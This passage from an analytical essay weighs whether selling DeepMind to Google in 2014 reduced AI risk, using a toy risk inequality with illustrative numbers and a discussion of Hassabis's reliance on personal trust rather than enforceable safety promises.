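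The way the sale provoked rivals may have mattered more. Altman and Musk planned OpenAI in 2015 partly because they did not want Google to build AGI first. An independent DeepMind, with 75 people and no data centres, would have worried them less. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT later pushed Google to merge its AI laboratories and rush out its own models.

Google was already acquiring leading AI researchers before it bought DeepMind. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and two of his students auctioned their new company. Huxiu says that DeepMind bid everything it had, $10m, and that Google won with $44m. One of the students was Ilya Sutskever, who later left Google for OpenAI. Even if Hassabis had refused to sell, Google would have had Hinton, Sutskever and the inventors of the transformer, and Musk would still have thought that Page was careless about AI. OpenAI might have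 started later or with less urgency, but someone would very likely have started a rival to Google.

Ownership also changed how fast DeepMind wanted to go, or at least how fast it had to. Late in 2022, weeks before ChatGPT came out, Hassabis told Perrigo, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," and complained that some people in his field "don't realize they're holding dangerous material". When Hassabis gave up running the laboratory in August 2026, Pichai told its staff that "we have to accelerate all this work", according to the messages from Pichai and Hassabis. In November Koray Kavukcuoglu, Hassabis's successor, said that AI models were helping to build better ones and that this was speeding up Google's progress, according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026). That is the first part of the process I. J. Good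 described in 1965, although people still direct it.

Google is not solely to blame for the change. OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company and have hurried just as much. If competition causes the haste, an independent DeepMind would have faced the same pressure.

### What else the founders could have done

One alternative was to stay independent. DeepMind had money in the bank, but it was losing the contest for talent, as the Hinton auction had shown. Huxiu describes Hassabis as tired of raising round after round and repeatedly having to prove the company's worth to investors. Each round would also have reduced the founders' control. If founders own 60% of a company and it sells a fifth of itself in each of four rounds, they end up with about 25%. They can keep a larger share of the votes than of the stock, as Page and Brin did at Google, but only if investors want the deal badly enough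 to accept it.

OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that a laboratory could fund frontier research without selling itself outright, and each raised billions of dollars. But by then language models had at least begun to show investors what AI could earn. DeepMind had nothing like that to show in 2013, when even Thiel had stopped investing. Staying independent would probably have meant a smaller, slower laboratory that might have run out of money. For somebody who thought that AGI could kill everyone, a slower DeepMind was bad only if DeepMind was more careful than whoever would otherwise get there first. The founders had argued from the beginning that it was.

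Facebook offered more money but would not accept the founders' conditions. Mallaby also reports that Hassabis was put off because Mark Zuckerberg seemed to find AI no more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Selling to Facebook would have brought much the same acceleration without a safety board or military ban, so Google was the better choice even if its promises were worth very little.

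DeepMind's founders could have accepted Musk's offer, though it never reached the company's board and nobody has published its terms. Musk cared more about the danger of AI than Page did. The best argument for his bid is that he might have had no reason to fund OpenAI if he had owned DeepMind. But it isn't clear that he could have raised the money to buy DeepMind, let alone another £1.25bn to cover three years of losses. He would also have faced Google, which had more computers and as strong a grudge as his. And the founders would still have had an owner. Musk's own AI company accepted the Pentagon's terms in 2026, when Anthropic refused them, so his worries in 2013 are weak evidence of how he would have run DeepMind thirteen years later.

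DeepMind could have formed a nonprofit, as OpenAI later did with richer backers. OpenAI announced $1bn in pledges in 2015, but has since said that it received less than $45m from Musk and a little over $90m from other donors. Those donations would have covered about ten weeks of DeepMind's losses in 2019. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and raised $1bn from Microsoft. In 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, in which the nonprofit at first held about 26% of the shares.

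OpenAI, a nonprofit that wanted to build AGI, also ended up needing a very large company. The delay gave it more bargaining power in 2019 than DeepMind had in 2014, and it sold Microsoft a share of its profits while keeping the right to appoint its own directors. A nonprofit that studied safety instead of building AGI could have been funded by donations, but Legg had rejected that course in 2008 because he doubted that a group that didn't build AGI first would affect anything.

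DeepMind had at least one other option, which was to rent computers and sell Google less than the whole company. Jeff Dean got a similar deal for his new laboratory in 2026, with Alphabet as an investor and supplier. But he was leaving after 27 years as one of Google's most admired engineers, and Google already had its own AI laboratory by then, whereas in 2014 it wanted to buy one.

### A sum with invented numbers

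Whether the sale reduced the danger depends on four quantities. Nobody knows any of them, but setting them out shows which disagreements matter. Let q be the chance that the promises hold when somebody needs them, and g the risk of catastrophe, in percentage points, that they remove if they do hold. Let a be the risk added by faster progress, and c the share of that acceleration which would have happened anyway. Selling lowers the risk if

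q·g > (1 − c)·a.

The left side is the protection the founders could expect from the promises, and the right side is the extra danger the sale caused.

Suppose, for illustration, that g is 10 points, a is 6 and c is 0.5. The sale then adds 3 points of risk through acceleration, and the promises remove more than that on average only if q is above 0.3. If q is 0.1, the promises remove 1 point on average, and selling fails the test even if 80% of the acceleration would have happened anyway, because the remaining 20% adds 1.2 points.

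| q | c | Risk removed by promises | Risk added by the sale | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 points | 3 points | 2 points safer |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 3 points | 3 points | None |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 point | 3 points | 2 points more dangerous |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 point | 1.2 points | 0.2 points more dangerous |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 point | 0.6 points | 0.4 points safer |

Someone who thinks AI would have advanced almost as fast without the sale can therefore accept very weak promises. This view is common among people who join AI companies to make them safer. It also makes DeepMind's work look less important, which is hard to reconcile with Hassabis telling Page that DeepMind might be Google's best purchase ever.

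The value of g deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. The promises covered only DeepMind's technology, so they could prevent a catastrophe only if DeepMind built the dangerous system. If DeepMind's chance of being first was one in four, then g is 10 points only if control by the safety board would have cut the danger from that system by 40 points, which is a great deal to expect of any board. And if the alternative was to stay independent, the founders would have controlled the technology without any promises, so part of what the promises offered was control that the sale had taken away.

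There is also reason to expect q to fall as the technology gains value. Google loses almost nothing by keeping a promise about a program that plays Atari games. With more valuable technology, it gives up more by keeping the promise, while the lawsuits, resignations and embarrassment it would face for breaking it don't grow nearly as fast. The military ban followed this pattern. It lasted while DeepMind's best-known products played board games, and it was gone by the time armies wanted Gemini. If an owner keeps its word for ten years, that may only mean it has not yet had a strong reason to break it.

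This breaks the simple formula, because it multiplies an average q by an average g. Imagine two equally likely futures. In the first, the technology is modest, the promises hold with probability 0.6, and they remove 2 points of risk. In the second it is enormously powerful, they hold with probability 0.1, and they would remove 18. The average q is 0.35 and the average g is 10, which gives 3.5 points and passes the test. But the true expected benefit is

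½ × (0.6 × 2) + ½ × (0.1 × 18) = 1.5 points,

half of what the promises needed to remove. Promises that hold mainly when little is at stake are worth much less than their average reliability suggests.

The inequality also counts only the risk of catastrophe, so it leaves out benefits such as AlphaFold and any medicine that comes from it. Hassabis puts great weight on such benefits. He told Perrigo that AI might cure all diseases within a decade or so, and that he would be very worried about society if he didn't know something so transformative was on its way. If he is right, each year of delay means more deaths, and some acceleration is worth a little extra risk. But AlphaFold is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it is a specialised program that predicts the shapes of molecules, and people could have built it without also trying to build AGI. It did need a rich laboratory willing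 to let scientists spend years on biology, and few existed outside Google.

The other large omission is influence that does not depend on a contract. The risk it removes, s, belongs on the left side. With q at 0.1 and c at 0.5, s has to exceed 2 points for the sale to make the world safer. The founders later defended what they did by arguing, in effect, that s is large.

### Trust and a seat at the table

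Hassabis told Mallaby that he had at first "wanted to ensure safety in a way that would be trustless", a programmers' term for systems that work even if the people in them don't trust each other. After years of talks, he decided to work on building real trust with Google instead. Turner quotes these remarks and Hassabis's explanation that he wanted a seat at the table so he could help decide safety questions when they came up. Andreas Kirsch, one of the Google DeepMind scientists who protested against the Pentagon contract, quotes him as saying more bluntly, "Safety isn't about governance structures."

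Suleyman, the founder who had most wanted legal limits, has come to a similar view. His opinion carries some weight because he no longer works for Google and has no need to protect it. But he went on to run AI at Microsoft, and people who run such divisions have an interest in believing that their own presence is what matters. Mallaby thinks that having somebody like Hassabis involved in decisions may be the best reassurance available.

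There is a decent case for relying on personal influence rather than enforceable rules. Nobody can write rules for every decision about a technology that doesn't exist yet, but a sensible person involved in those decisions can respond to events as they happen. Project Mario took six years and got the founders nothing they could enforce. Two years after it ended, Pichai put Hassabis in charge of nearly all of Google's AI research, which he probably wouldn't have done if Hassabis had still been trying to leave. The laboratory has a large safety staff, and in 2024 it adopted a policy of testing its models for dangerous abilities, although no known contract required this. An influential chief executive who worried about extinction would have been worth more than a panel that met once, if those had been the only choices.

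Turner asks what the seat has produced. He considers the Pentagon contract the clearest ethical test Gemini is ever likely to face, and its reported terms gave the employees who objected nothing binding. "What steering?" he writes to colleagues who say they are staying to steer the company. He concedes that Hassabis's presence may have averted something worse, but says the terms were already close to the worst he could imagine. He also thinks that when people sign a pledge and stay after their company appears to break it, they make the next pledge less believable.

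Kirsch makes the same objection with a timeline of lapsed safeguards that ends with the contract, which he calls the litmus test of Hassabis's bet on trust. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy closely, is more forgiving about the outcome but harsher about what Hassabis said. He could have accepted it if Pichai had overruled Hassabis, though this would have meant that the strategy of steering Google was failing, but he could not accept Hassabis's insistence that the principles had not changed.

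One contract is a small sample, and military sales were never the danger that worried the founders most. Having a say in Google's decisions could still matter if a model shows signs of escaping human control, even if it made no difference to the Pentagon contract. Google's executives gain nothing from a catastrophe, so they would have much more reason to listen. In the critics' example, Google was also under pressure from the American government, which had just punished Anthropic for refusing.

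But the episode weakens one part of the argument. Influence without a contract works only if the person is willing to use it when he has something to lose, and outsiders can't see whether he has done so. If Hassabis argued against the terms and lost, his influence was weak. If he didn't argue, perhaps because he agreed with the decision, his seat didn't protect people who had relied on his earlier promises. Perrigo points out that only a few companies own enough computers to create AGI, which gives Google more leverage over Hassabis than he might like to admit. Hassabis can't easily threaten to leave if he wants to finish his life's work.

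Trust has a second weakness because it belongs to a person and can't be passed to a successor. In the August 2026 messages from Pichai and Hassabis, Hassabis told his staff that AGI was "close at hand" and that he was handing over the running of the laboratory. He had counted on being present for the decisive moment, but he became an adviser just as he thought it was arriving. He may have more influence in that role, with time to talk to governments and access to Pichai. Nolan reported that Alphabet's shares fell by around 5% that day. Dean's departure and a late model may explain some of the fall, but investors seem to have thought that the change mattered.

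Hassabis did not sit on DeepMind's board, either. The company listed only two directors for 2024, Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan, neither of them a founder. This is normal for a subsidiary whose real decisions happen elsewhere in the group, but it meant his influence depended on his job and on Pichai's opinion of him.

Hassabis did not have to choose between building trust with Google and having a contract that would still work if that trust failed. The founders originally wanted both. He can fairly reply that pressing for the contract was damaging the trust. But if asking for an enforceable limit was enough to make Google distrust him, the trust was too weak to replace one.

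### What the founders could have known

It would be unfair to blame the founders for much of what went wrong. In January 2014 nobody could have predicted ChatGPT, Page's retirement, or an American government that would punish a company for limiting military use of its models. Few people would have guessed that a start-up without a product could raise billions for AI research, so the founders probably underrated independence for good reasons. They also could not have known that their bet on games would win them a Nobel Prize in chemistry but leave them behind in language models.

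Other facts were plain at the time. Any company lawyer could have told the founders how much power a sole shareholder has, and they knew the contract was secret. Legg had publicly worried about an arms race in 2011, and selling to one of the world's largest companies could obviously start one.

Above all, they knew their own forecasts. Legg's implied an even chance that Google's promises would face their hardest test by 2028, when the technology would be worth more than anything else Google owned and the founders might no longer be in charge. Someone who believed this had good reason to want Google's computers, but also more reason than almost anyone else to ask what would make Google keep its promises once it no longer wanted to.
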